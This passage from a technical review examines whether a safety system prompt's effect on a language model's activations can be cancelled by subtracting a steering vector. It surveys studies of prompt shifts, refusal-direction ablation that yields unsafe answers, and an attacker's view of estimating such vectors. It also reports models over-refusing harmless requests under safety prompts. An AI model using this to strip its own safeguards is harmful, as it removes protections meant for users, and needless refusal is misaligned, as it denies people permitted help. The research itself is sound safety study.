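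Wang and colleagues found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. They present this as evidence against Petrov and colleagues' explanation of why prefix tuning performs poorly on large models. The finding doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues' proof, which concerns attention within one layer. For a safety prompt, it means that the formula w(P − C) describes only the first step of the prompt's effect, because each layer changes the input to the next.

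### Replacing a prompt with changes to the weights

Other results exactly describe a prompt's effect through all the layers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a model can produce the same output without a context as with it, if its weights change in the right way for each token.

Their argument starts with one attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron. For a given token, let a be the attention layer's output without the prompt and a + δ its output with the prompt. The perceptron begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. To make it respond to a as it would to a + δ, the change ΔW has to satisfy ΔW a = Wδ. Many matrices do, and the smallest is

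ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This matrix has rank one, meaning that it responds only to the direction of a and has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention output past the perceptron, so the stream would still lack the prompt's contribution. A second patch adds that contribution, δ, to the perceptron's bias, a vector that the perceptron adds to its output.

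An exact replacement for a prompt therefore includes a vector addition at each layer, as in the additive hypothesis, but both δ and ΔW depend on the token. Suppose W is the number 2, and the prompt changes one token's attention output from 3 to 4.5 and another's from 1 to 4. With the prompt, the perceptron computes 2 × 4.5 = 9 for the first token and 2 × 4 = 8 for the second. To get the same results without the prompt, the weight would have to be 3 for the first token (3 × 3 = 9) and 8 for the second (8 × 1 = 8).

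Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the patched and prompted activations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to the designs behind models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral, several of which have no bias to patch. In Gemma, the patches go to two weight matrices and a scaling vector. In tests on Gemma 3 with the context removed and fresh patches for every new token, the model's output probabilities almost perfectly matched those it gave with the context, though the plain version of the method was numerically unstable at low precision.

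These theorems give limited information about subtraction because they hold for any prompt, however irregular its effect. They hold this widely because the patches contain the measured difference δ. Dherin and colleagues note that the model never computes δ in a single run and that obtaining it requires comparing runs with and without the context. By the same algebra, a patch for each token and layer could restore the unprompted output with the prompt still in place, but finding those patches would also require the unprompted activations. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed weight change generally can't represent a context exactly.

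### What averaging keeps and what it loses

A fixed approximation may still be good enough. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for one set of changes that would stand in for an instruction on all inputs. They replaced the individual vectors δ_i with their mean, which they call a thought vector, and the individual matrices with a single thought matrix M, chosen to minimise

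Σ_i ‖M a_i − W δ_i‖².

The thought vector is the average shift that a prompt causes in the attention output. The paper presents this as a justification for the usual way of making steering vectors, but the justification is limited because even the best fixed vector may approximate the prompt's effect poorly. The thought matrix M recovers some of the variation lost in averaging, since its effect, Ma, changes with the token's activation a.

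For the two tokens in the earlier example, δ is 1.5 and 3, so the thought vector is 2.25. The best single M is 1.5, which raises the weight from 2 to 3.5. The perceptron then computes 10.5 instead of 9 for the first token and 3.5 instead of 8 for the second. If δ were proportional to a, one matrix would give the exact output for both tokens, but here the token with the smaller activation has the larger shift.

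On real tasks the loss ranged from nothing to a great deal. Mazzawi and colleagues compared the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 under a written instruction with a patched copy that never saw the instruction:

| Task | Instruction in prompt | Patched, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or multiply a list of numbers (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English (accuracy) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
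| Name a country's capital (accuracy) | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up 32 invented facts (accuracy) | 100% | 91% |
| Rewrite toxic comments (share still toxic) | 6.7% | 6.2% |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. The rewritten comments were about as clean as those produced with the instruction, but less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites, scoring 62 compared with 68 with the instruction. Recall of the invented facts was much worse when the question used a different template from the examples, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

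All of these scores come from the vector and the matrix together, so they overstate what a vector could do alone. Each instruction also called for the same operation on every input, and every comment in the rewriting task was already toxic. A safety prompt, by contrast, should lead to refusals for some requests and ordinary answers for others, so averaging its effect could lose more of it.

### When one added vector matches a prompt

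In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask whether adding a vector to one existing token can reproduce a prompt's effect on an attention head's output, which is a narrower question than Mazzawi and colleagues asked. They compare a request followed by an extra prompt token with the same request with a vector r added to its last token instead.

In the prompted run, the head averages over the last token, the prompt token, and the rest of the text. To replace the first two and produce the same output, the displaced token needs an attention weight equal to the sum of their weights and a value equal to the weighted average of their values. For example, if the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, then the displaced token needs weight 4 and value (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5.

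The first theorem shows that a suitable r exists for a given query if some direction changes the attention that the token receives without changing its value. One part of r sets the token's value, and another part, along that direction, adjusts its attention weight. A second theorem covers prompts of several tokens and the displacement of several positions by the same r.

However, r depends on the query. If another token gives the last token and the prompt token a weight of 1 each, their average value becomes 4, but the displaced token still has a value of 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match still holds when the query changes if the change preserves both the ratio between the two original weights and the factor by which r multiplies the displaced token's weight. These conditions rule out at most two directions of change. If the query also moves in a ruled-out direction, the error grows at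 most in proportion to the distance.

Each additional prompt token can add another ratio to preserve and so rule out another direction. With 64-number queries, a 63-token prompt could rule out all of them, leaving an exact match guaranteed only for the query that r was built for. Displacing more tokens doesn't help, because those tokens add more ratios to preserve. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so with a longer prompt a good match is still possible but no longer guaranteed.

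Zhu and Zhu's tests on the open model OLMo 3 7B, with 100 examples, were consistent with this account. As they added prompt tokens or displaced more positions, the set of harmless query changes shrank and the mismatch in attention output tended to grow. They also fitted a vector to match a four-token prompt and then altered the query. The error started very small and rose with the query's distance from the matching set. These measurements used the model's real attention computation, including the normalisation and position encoding that the theorems leave out.

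They also fitted vectors to match a safety prompt across all heads of a layer, and compared them with a difference in means between benign and harmful examples. The two pointed in broadly similar directions at every depth they tested. They call the two "highly correlated" in the main text, but more cautiously describe "partial directional alignment" in the appendix. Their behavioural tests of brief steering used the difference in means rather than the constructed vectors, so those results don't test the theorems directly.

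### From imitating a prompt to removing it

The theorems cover one layer and hold the query and the original activations of the surrounding text fixed. Zhu and Zhu state that they have not established a match over a full run of the model. Even within a layer, the heads share the same r, and there may be no r that suits them all. Zhu and Zhu also analyze a prompt placed after the request, and describe a prompt placed before it only as an analogous case.

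Removal has an additional problem because the prompt stays in the context. As before, the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. If there is no other text, the head outputs 5, and it should output 2 once the prompt's influence is removed. Reversing Zhu and Zhu's construction would give the last token a weight of 1 − 3 = −2, so that the two weights add up to the original 1. This isn't possible, because attention weights are exponentials and can't be negative.

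A displaced token could instead cancel the prompt with an extreme value. With its weight still at 1, a value of −10 gives the required output, (−10 + 18)/4 = 2. But for a query that weights both tokens equally, the same value gives (−10 + 6)/2 = −2, when the output should still be 2. Correcting the head's output directly is less fragile in this example. The two queries need corrections of 3 and 2, so subtracting 2.5 from both leaves each output off by only 0.5.

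The fixed-state assumption is more demanding when removing a prompt's influence than when imitating it. If a vector imitates an absent prompt, a small error makes the imitation slightly weaker or less accurate. But when the prompt is present and the vector has to cancel it, any remaining error changes the next layer's queries, which are again compared with the prompt's keys and used to weight its values. The correction needed at that layer therefore depends partly on how well the previous one worked.

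## How much of an instruction's effect is the same for every input?

Under the attention formula, a prompt shift can be nearly constant across inputs or vary widely, so the size of the common part has to be measured. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured it for ordinary task instructions, such as a request to name the emotion in a story.

### The same inputs under two prompts

Each model processed its inputs twice, once under a prompt A and once under a prompt B. For short stories, A might be "What topic is this text about?" and B "What emotion does this text express?" Three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) received stories, passages in different writing styles, and sentences containing numbers. Three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) answered questions about photographs and about photographs redrawn in the style of various painters.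 Each of the six datasets had between 1,000 and 1,920 inputs.

For every input and layer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. They then looked for a map that would turn the activations under A into those under B. They tried five kinds of map, each of which includes the previous ones as special cases:

| Map | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
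| Translation | x + b | Adding one vector to every activation |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turning or reflecting the whole set and resizing it |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | A separate scale for each rotated axis |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Any linear mixing of dimensions |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Curved changes, fitted by a small neural network |

Here x is an activation, a and b are vectors, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix and M is any matrix. The first row is the additive hypothesis with a second prompt in place of "no prompt".

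The researchers fitted each map on four fifths of the inputs and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every input had served as a test. A map that had merely memorised its training inputs would therefore score badly. The score for map k is the share of the change that it explains:

R²_k = 1 − RSS_k / RSS_0.

RSS_0 is the total squared distance between the activations under A and under B, and RSS_k is the squared distance that remains after applying the map. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the map did no better than leaving the activations alone. Each map's contribution is its score minus the score of the simpler map before it.

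For translation, the score has a simple meaning in terms of the average shift v̄ and the interaction r. Apart from sampling error,

R² = ‖v̄‖² / (‖v̄‖² + average of ‖r‖²),

which is the common part's share of the mean squared shift.

A constant shift can account for a large share of a prompt's effect and still be seriously wrong. The invented safety prompt raised a harmless request's refusal score from 1 to 2 and a harmful request's from 4 to 9. The shifts are 1 and 5, so RSS_0 is 1 + 25 = 26. Adding the mean shift of 3 to the unprompted scores gives 4 and 7, each off by 2, so the remaining squared error is 8 and R² is 1 − 8/26 = 0.69. The mean shift accounts for 69% of the prompt's effect, but it leaves the gap between the two requests at 3, whereas the prompt widened it to 7.

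Now suppose the prompt also moves both requests by 10 along a second dimension unrelated to refusal. RSS_0 becomes 226 and the remaining error is still 8, so R² rises to 0.96, even though the vector predicts refusal no better than before.

### How the shares vary with depth and model

Translation explained the largest share for every type of prompt pair that Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried. The affine map added the next largest amount, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. The paper plots these shares by layer for each model rather than giving one overall percentage.

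The curves show that translation dominated in the early layers and remained substantial in later ones. The more flexible maps contributed mostly in the middle and late layers, and their contributions peaked near the end. A single vector therefore described the prompt's effect best in the early layers, where the effect was smallest. The squared size of the change there was between 0.01% and 1% of the squared size of the activations, compared with between 10% and 100% in the last layers.

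OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in its early layers than Llama 3 and Qwen3 did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama 3 and Qwen3 represent the instruction early on as a compact code that is much the same for every input. OPT is the only one of the three without instruction training, which might explain the difference, but one such model is too few to tell. Among the image models, BLIP-2 depended most on translation in its late layers.

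Pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?", needed more rotation and mixing than pairs of open questions. This is mildly discouraging for subtraction, because deciding whether to refuse resembles answering a yes-or-no question about the request.

These rankings may also understate how well the flexible maps can perform. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so an affine map between its activations has almost 17 million entries in M, and the researchers estimated them from at most about 1,500 training inputs. More data could only have improved the estimate of M, while the mean of 1,500 shifts is already fairly precise. Cheng and Kriegeskorte similarly treat their nonlinear map's score as a lower bound.

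### What one vector cannot change

Under the emotion prompt, sad stories are close together in the model's activations and far from joyful ones. Under the topic prompt, the stories group by topic instead. Adding the same vector to every story's activations can't produce this regrouping, because it leaves the distances between stories unchanged.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured the regrouping in two ways. They compared the distances between activations with the distances the task would suggest, such as the difference in the number of people between two photographs. They also checked whether inputs with the same correct answer form tight, well-separated clusters. Neither translation nor rotation with uniform scaling can change either score. Axis-wise scaling brought the activations somewhat closer to the arrangement under prompt B, and the affine map brought them much closer. The nonlinear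 map did best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis-wise scaling.

They also tested whether the maps change a model's behavior. They ran the model under prompt A, replaced the final token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. They used a keyword check to score whether the answer addressed prompt B's question and whether it was correct. Translation alone improved the answers, and each more flexible map brought the results closer to those from inserting the actual activation from prompt B.

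In one of their tests, prompt A asked whether there were people in a photograph and prompt B asked how many. Their sample outputs for LLaVA-OneVision cover seven photographs. The unmodified model answered "yes" to five and "no" to two. Translation by the vector changed all five "yes" answers to numbers, four of which matched the number the model gave with prompt B's own activation. It left both "no" answers unchanged, whereas the affine map changed them to zero.

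For Qwen3-VL, the same pair of prompts gave a different result. In all five examples listed, after translation the model still said there were people in the image but didn't count them. With the affine map, it gave the count in all five.

Translation did worst when prompt A had nothing to do with the picture. When A was "What is 2+2?", LLaVA-OneVision answered "4" for every photograph. After translation it answered "two" for six of the seven, including photographs with no people and one with five people. The vector evidently made the model answer with a count, but did not make that count depend on the photograph. Adding rotation and uniform scaling made the answers follow the pictures in most cases. These are selected examples, but they agree with the averages. They show that a fixed vector can change the kind of answer a model gives without making the answer depend correctly on the input.

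Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that the smaller, structured remainder is "where the operational consequences of prompting are disproportionately concentrated". For a safety prompt, this remainder could include the difference between the prompt's effects on harmful and harmless requests. If so, subtracting a vector could remove most of the prompt's effect on activations without restoring the unprompted model's decisions about which requests to refuse.

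### A disagreement about what prompts do to representations

An earlier study, *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025), found no such orderly regrouping. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy expected that a prompt about toxicity would make toxic comments easier to tell apart from others, and that an irrelevant prompt would not. They placed 25 prompts, five of them made of random words, in front of texts and compared the results with the bare text. To measure how well the models separated the classes, they trained linear classifiers on the models' internal representations of the text.

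The prompt's relevance made no consistent difference. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT's representations generally improved with any prompt, even random words, while GPT-2's got worse. On other tasks the pattern was different.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which have at most a few hundred million parameters and no instruction training, and in their main tests averaged the activations of many tokens. They say that their findings may not hold for larger, instruction-tuned models. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used larger, mostly instruction-tuned models and looked at the token just before the answer, where an effect on the answer should be easiest to see. Their results are the better guide to chat models, though the earlier study is a reason not to assume that every model reorganises its activations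 to suit the prompt.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also tested the case where a prompt acts only by translation, moving every comment's representation by the same vector. They computed the representation of each comment and of each prompt separately and averaged the two, which also halves all distances. In one version of the test, the classifier's score stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 with every prompt they used and with no prompt.

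This is expected, because a classifier trained on the shifted data can move its threshold. But the later layers of a language model have fixed weights and can't adjust, so a uniform shift can carry activations across a threshold that was set before the shift. This is why translation changed the models' answers in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiment without changing how the inputs lay relative to one another. Subtracting a vector could therefore change how often a model refuses even if the prompt's effect was far from uniform across requests.

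### How well a fitted vector transfers

An attacker or researcher would have to estimate a vector from some requests and apply it to others, and perhaps to a prompt with different wording. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested both kinds of transfer on a few combinations of model and task.

For Llama 3, maps fitted to a paraphrase of the emotion question described the original question's effect almost as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision, this held mainly in the deeper layers.

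Changing the inputs mattered more. When the researchers fitted the maps on emotional stories and applied them to the passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less in Llama 3's deeper layers than on the stories. Fitting on the passages and testing on the stories worked better. The average shift therefore depends partly on the inputs used to compute it, so a vector that works well on one collection of requests could work poorly on another.

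The experiment also differs from removing a safety prompt in several ways. None of the instructions was a safety prompt, and each applied the same question to every input. Both runs included an instruction, so the maps describe switching from one instruction to another, not removing one. The replacement affected one token at one layer.

The choice of token probably also helped translation. The last token before the answer is part of the conversation's fixed format, so for a given model it is the same for every input. The words in a request or answer differ from one another, and their shifts could vary much more.

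### From one token to the next

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this variation. They instructed models to show a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing with them), and saved the answers. They then ran each answer through the model with and without the instruction to get the prompt shift for each token.

They set out two assumptions that would make this shift equivalent to a fixed steering vector:

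1. The shift has the same direction for every token.
2. The shift has the same size for every token.

The second assumption clearly failed, because the shift was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. For sycophancy, it was consistently larger at the beginnings and ends of sentences and at places where the answer could have become more or less sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte found similar variation for other traits and models.

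A vector can score reasonably well on explained variance while moving many tokens that the prompt hardly affected. Suppose a prompt shifts one token by 0.2 and another by 3.8 in the same direction. Subtracting the mean shift of 2 pushes the first token 1.8 below its unprompted value. The mean still explains 55% of the squared shift, because the second token accounts for nearly all of the total.

Heyman and Vandeputte found something like this in practice. They measured each steering method's error relative to the size of the prompt shift, so an error of 1 is as bad as not steering. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, every single-layer method they plotted had an error above 1 at the steered layer. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the rest of the model partly corrected the unnatural change. Averaging relative errors gives a lot of weight to tokens with small shifts,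 so translation could still explain most of the variance at a single, well-chosen token.

### Letting the strength vary

Their remedy keeps the single direction but lets the strength depend on the token. A simple formula computes the strength from the token's activation before steering:

strength = max(0, h·w + b),

where h is the activation and the vector w and the number b are learned. This can give zero for tokens that the prompt would leave alone.

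They compared it with fixed vectors on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model graded how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each method so that its answers were about as coherent as those produced by a written instruction.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
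| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, varying the vector's strength by token improved the score by 9 to 25 points over a fixed vector trained the same way. The difference in means did much worse than either. But with vectors at every layer, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the fixed vectors did slightly better on the smaller Llama model. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that with fixed vectors, the model's later layers redistribute the effect to the appropriate tokens.

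This is the study's best evidence that subtraction is feasible, because the fixed vectors at all layers produced the behaviour and brought the activations fairly close to the prompted ones. But those vectors were trained jointly to match prompted activations, which is more demanding than averaging. The experiment also added a trait to a model with no instruction present, and didn't test whether subtracting the same vectors would remove the trait with the instruction still in the context.

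The gap between fixed and token-specific steering was larger for formatting instructions. Without steering or an instruction, Phi-3-mini met the required format 11.9% of the time. The rate was 11.6% with a trained fixed vector at one layer, 62.8% with token-specific strength, and 72.5% with the written instruction. The researchers didn't tune the overall strength in this test, so a stronger fixed vector might have done better. On a third benchmark, which covers 500 varied concepts per model, token-specific strength either helped or made almost no difference on the larger of the two models, depending on the training method.

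The formatting test also cast doubt on the first assumption. Heyman and Vandeputte trained two versions of the token-specific method, one to match the prompted activations and one only to make the desired answer more likely. On Phi-3-mini at one layer, the first version followed the required format 29.3% of the time and the second 62.8%. For several types of instruction, training hardly improved the match to the prompted activations, which suggests that no single direction could capture their effect. The second version succeeded because it could produce the right answers by other means. A vector found that way need not resemble the prompt's effect, so it would be a poor candidate for subtraction.

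They also compared instructions that ask for the same trait in different words. In the later layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the activations under one sycophancy instruction were closer to those produced by their all-layer method than to those under other sycophancy instructions. Instructions with the same purpose thus produce noticeably different activations, so a vector taken from one safety prompt might not cancel another that has the same effect on behaviour. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's paraphrases transferred better, but they were short questions about a single attribute, and the comparison covered only the token before the answer.

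### Subtracting an empty template

Some researchers already subtract a prompt's influence from activations as a routine cleaning step. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, did this as part of a method for finding which words led a model to classify a text as it did. They trained three models to classify product reviews, hateful comments and fake news. They put each text inside a template with instructions and found that the template strongly affected the activations of the text's own tokens.

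To remove it, they ran the template with no text inside and took the activation just before where the text would begin. They called this vector the "instruction bias" and subtracted it from the activation at every token of the real text.

This vector is the whole activation of a different token, so it does not estimate the prompt shift. If a word's activation is 5 with the template and 3 without it, the shift is 2. If the activation of the template's own token is 4, subtracting it from 5 leaves 1 instead of 3. An empty template is also an unusual input, so it could have its own bias, like the "N/A" input in the tests of Batch Calibration.

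Joshi and colleagues tested whether the subtraction improved their rankings. They measured the share of important words, as chosen by GPT-4.1, that the method found. Without subtraction, this share fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on the reviews and by at most 1 point on the other two tasks. For Llama-3.2-3B on positive reviews, for example, it fell from 76% to 73%.

The small differences are partly due to the method. It ranks each word by the change in activation from the previous token to that word, and subtracting the same vector from both tokens' activations leaves that change unchanged. The subtraction can affect the ranking only through the general patterns that the method compares these changes to. Joshi and colleagues did not compare the corrected activations with those from a run without the template, so the test provides little evidence about whether they had removed the prompt's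 effect.

One of their measurements does fit the other evidence. The text's activations were nearly orthogonal to the instruction vector in the middle layers and became more similar to it in later layers. They interpret this as the model shifting from representing the text to following the instruction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also found that the prompt's effect grew with depth.

### Additivity in the output

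A different kind of additivity appears in the probabilities that models assign to whole responses. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* describes each of 552 models by the log-probability it assigns to each response in a fixed list. The researchers then edited the prompts in two ways, by adding "Let's think step by step" at the end and by repeating the prompt. They compared the effect of making both edits with the sum of their separate effects.

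The two were close, with a median error of 0.062 and a mean of 0.081. After the researchers removed each model's average log-probability, the median was 0.074 and the mean 0.095. The edits also changed that average almost additively, with a correlation of 0.987 between the predicted and actual changes. On five question-answering benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in score ranged from 0.837 to 0.923.

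The error figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the researchers added the model's difference from the average of all the models to the edits' effect, then divided the error by the size of the total. If the combined edits had an effect of 10, the model differed from the average by 90 in the same direction, and the prediction was off by 6, the reported error would be 0.06, even though the prediction was off by 60% of the effect. The correlations don't have this problem, but they can be high even when the predictions are consistently too large or too small.

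Edits can also be additive without having the same effect on every request. Suppose one edit changes the log-probabilities of two responses by +1 and −3, a second changes them by +2 and 0, and both together change them by +3 and −3. The effects add exactly, yet neither edit affects both responses equally. If the passages of a long product prompt were additive in this way, removing the safety passage would change the log-probabilities of answers to a given request by the same amount whatever the other passages said. That change could still differ between requests, so additivity doesn't guarantee that one vector could remove the passage's effect for all of them.

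According to the paper, approximate additivity follows if each edit changes the log-probabilities roughly linearly, and other kinds of edit remain untested. The two edits tested added text after the request and did not restrict the answer. A safety passage usually comes before the request, and whether it applies can depend on the request and the surrounding instructions.

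## What do safety prompts do to the representation of a request?

Unlike the instructions in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, a safety prompt requires different treatment for different requests, so its effect could vary more. In an early study from 2024, Zheng and colleagues examined this in eight chat models with about seven billion parameters each.

They tested two explanations of why safety prompts work. One is that models answer harmful requests because they fail to recognise them, and the prompt improves recognition. The other is that models recognise harmful requests but answer anyway, and the prompt makes them more inclined to refuse. The difference matters for subtraction because better recognition would move harmful and harmless requests apart, which no single vector can undo, whereas a general inclination to refuse could be one shift applied to every request, which subtracting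 a single vector could undo.

### Recognition or readiness to refuse

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in pairs built on the same verb. In one pair, the harmful request was about how to dispose of evidence after a crime, and the harmless one was about how to dispose of recyclable materials. The two sets averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so neither length nor format could explain a difference in activations. The researchers gave each model the requests with no system prompt and with each of three safety prompts: Meta's prompt for LLaMA-2, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's.

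The prompts greatly changed some models' behaviour. Orca-2 complied with 54% of the harmful requests without a prompt and 2% with the LLaMA-2 prompt. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. An early Mistral model's compliance fell from 65% to 20% with the full LLaMA-2 prompt, but only to 55% with the short one. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, most in LLaMA-2's chat version.

Zheng and colleagues plotted the top-layer activation of the last input token in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Harmful and harmless requests were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The three prompts moved requests in similar directions. These directions usually had a component toward more refusals, even for harmless requests. The researchers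 therefore rejected the first explanation and accepted the second.

Their evidence supports the second explanation but does not fully rule out the first. A straight line already separated most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones, which left little room for improvement. Ambiguous requests would have been a harder test. Principal components show the directions in which activations vary most, but a small difference in another direction could still affect whether the model refuses. The top layer is the last step before the model chooses its next token, so activations there may reflect what it is about to write more than how it understood the request.

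The plots also give only weak support for a constant shift, because shifts in similar directions can still differ in size and exact direction, and the movement towards refusal was clearest for the harmful requests. The researchers did not report how much of the shift was common to all requests.

### Newer models, judged by their answers

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put much the same question to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without looking at activations. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

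d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more willingness to refuse.

If a prompt adds the same amount to every request's refusal score, c changes but d′ does not. Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones without the prompt. The z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. With the prompt, the rates might become 98% and 50%. The z values are then 2 and 0, so d′ is still 2 and c has fallen to −1.

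Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern across eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in c that other factors did not, but only 8% for d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41).

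These comparisons were between different system prompts and left out the runs with no prompt. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. A stable d′ also doesn't show that a prompt shifts every score by the same amount, because d′ measures the gap between the two groups relative to their spread. If a prompt doubled every refusal score, the gap and the spread would both double and d′ would stay the same, but subtracting a fixed vector could not undo the doubling.

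How far a safety prompt moves harmless requests seems to depend on the prompt and the request. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tested the LLaMA-2 prompt on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On the hardest set, compliance fell from 60.9% to 25.0% for Gemma-7B and from 27.3% to 0.7% for Llama-3-8B, but rose slightly for LLaMA-2-13B. By contrast, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, used a safety instruction that also told models to answer benign requests normally. On harmless questions about images, it changed refusal rates by between −2.3 and +13.2 percentage points, and three of the six changes were too small to distinguish from zero. A prompt worded like this might move harmful requests much further than harmless ones, but the study did not test harmful requests.

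### Prompts trained to push requests apart

Zheng and colleagues also produced the clearest evidence that a prompt's effect need not be a constant shift. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), replaces the words of a safety prompt with the vectors that represent them, then trains those vectors while leaving the model unchanged.

Let Δ be how far the training has moved a request's activation from where the written prompt put it, measured in a few principal components. Let w be the direction in which the model's refusals increase. The main part of the training loss is

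−log σ(w·Δ) for a harmful request,
−log(1 − σ(w·Δ)) for a harmless one,

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls when harmful requests move along w and harmless ones move against it. In tests on a separate set of harmful requests, this training cut compliance under the LLaMA-2 prompt from 10.3% to 1.4%.

The same trained prompt is used for every request, but it is trained to move harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions, so no single vector could undo both movements. The attention formula allows this because each request can weight the prompt's value vectors differently.

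The result shows what a prompt can do, but ordinary safety prompts consist of words and most were not optimised for this purpose, so they may not behave the same way. Still, the result rules out any general argument that a prompt must act as a fixed vector just because its text is fixed.

### The refusal direction

Zheng and colleagues estimated a direction of increasing refusal from how often the models refused. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues instead computed the refusal direction r as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. They took these activations from the chat-format tokens that follow the request, just before the model answers, and tested the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

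Their causal evidence comes from both ablating and adding the refusal direction. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

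A safety prompt that makes a model refuse more could work by moving activations along r, and Zheng and colleagues' plots are consistent with that. But the experiments by Arditi and colleagues show only that changing the component along r is enough to change refusal, so a prompt might also change refusal in another way.

### Where "no refusal" lies

Later work has complicated the picture of a single direction. Marshall and colleagues, who objected to setting the refusal component to zero, measure the component from a reference activation h₀:

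α = r·(h − h₀) / ‖r‖².

This is an affine function of h because h₀ contributes a constant term. They set h₀ to the average activation on examples without refusal, so α = 0 represents ordinary compliance and α = 1 represents the average level in refusals.

Under the formula, adding or subtracting a fixed vector has unpredictable results because it changes α by the same amount for every request, so the outcome depends on α's starting value. In experiments on Llama 3 8B, adding a vector made the model refuse a harmless request, while it still refused a harmful one, as it would have without the addition. Setting α to a chosen value instead brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts much closer together. This method also improved control on other models in a set of ten, though not perfectly.

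The right reference for undoing a safety prompt, however, is each request's own score without the prompt. Setting every request to the average compliant activation would remove the prompt's effect, but also the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### Several directions with something in common

Arditi and colleagues treated harmful requests as a single group and compared them with harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusals into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that assume the model has a body. They computed a direction for each category in three models.

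The directions differed. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Part of this similarity may arise because the researchers computed all but one of the directions by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless requests. If that average and the averages for two categories were equally long and at right angles to one another, subtracting it from each category's average would give two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

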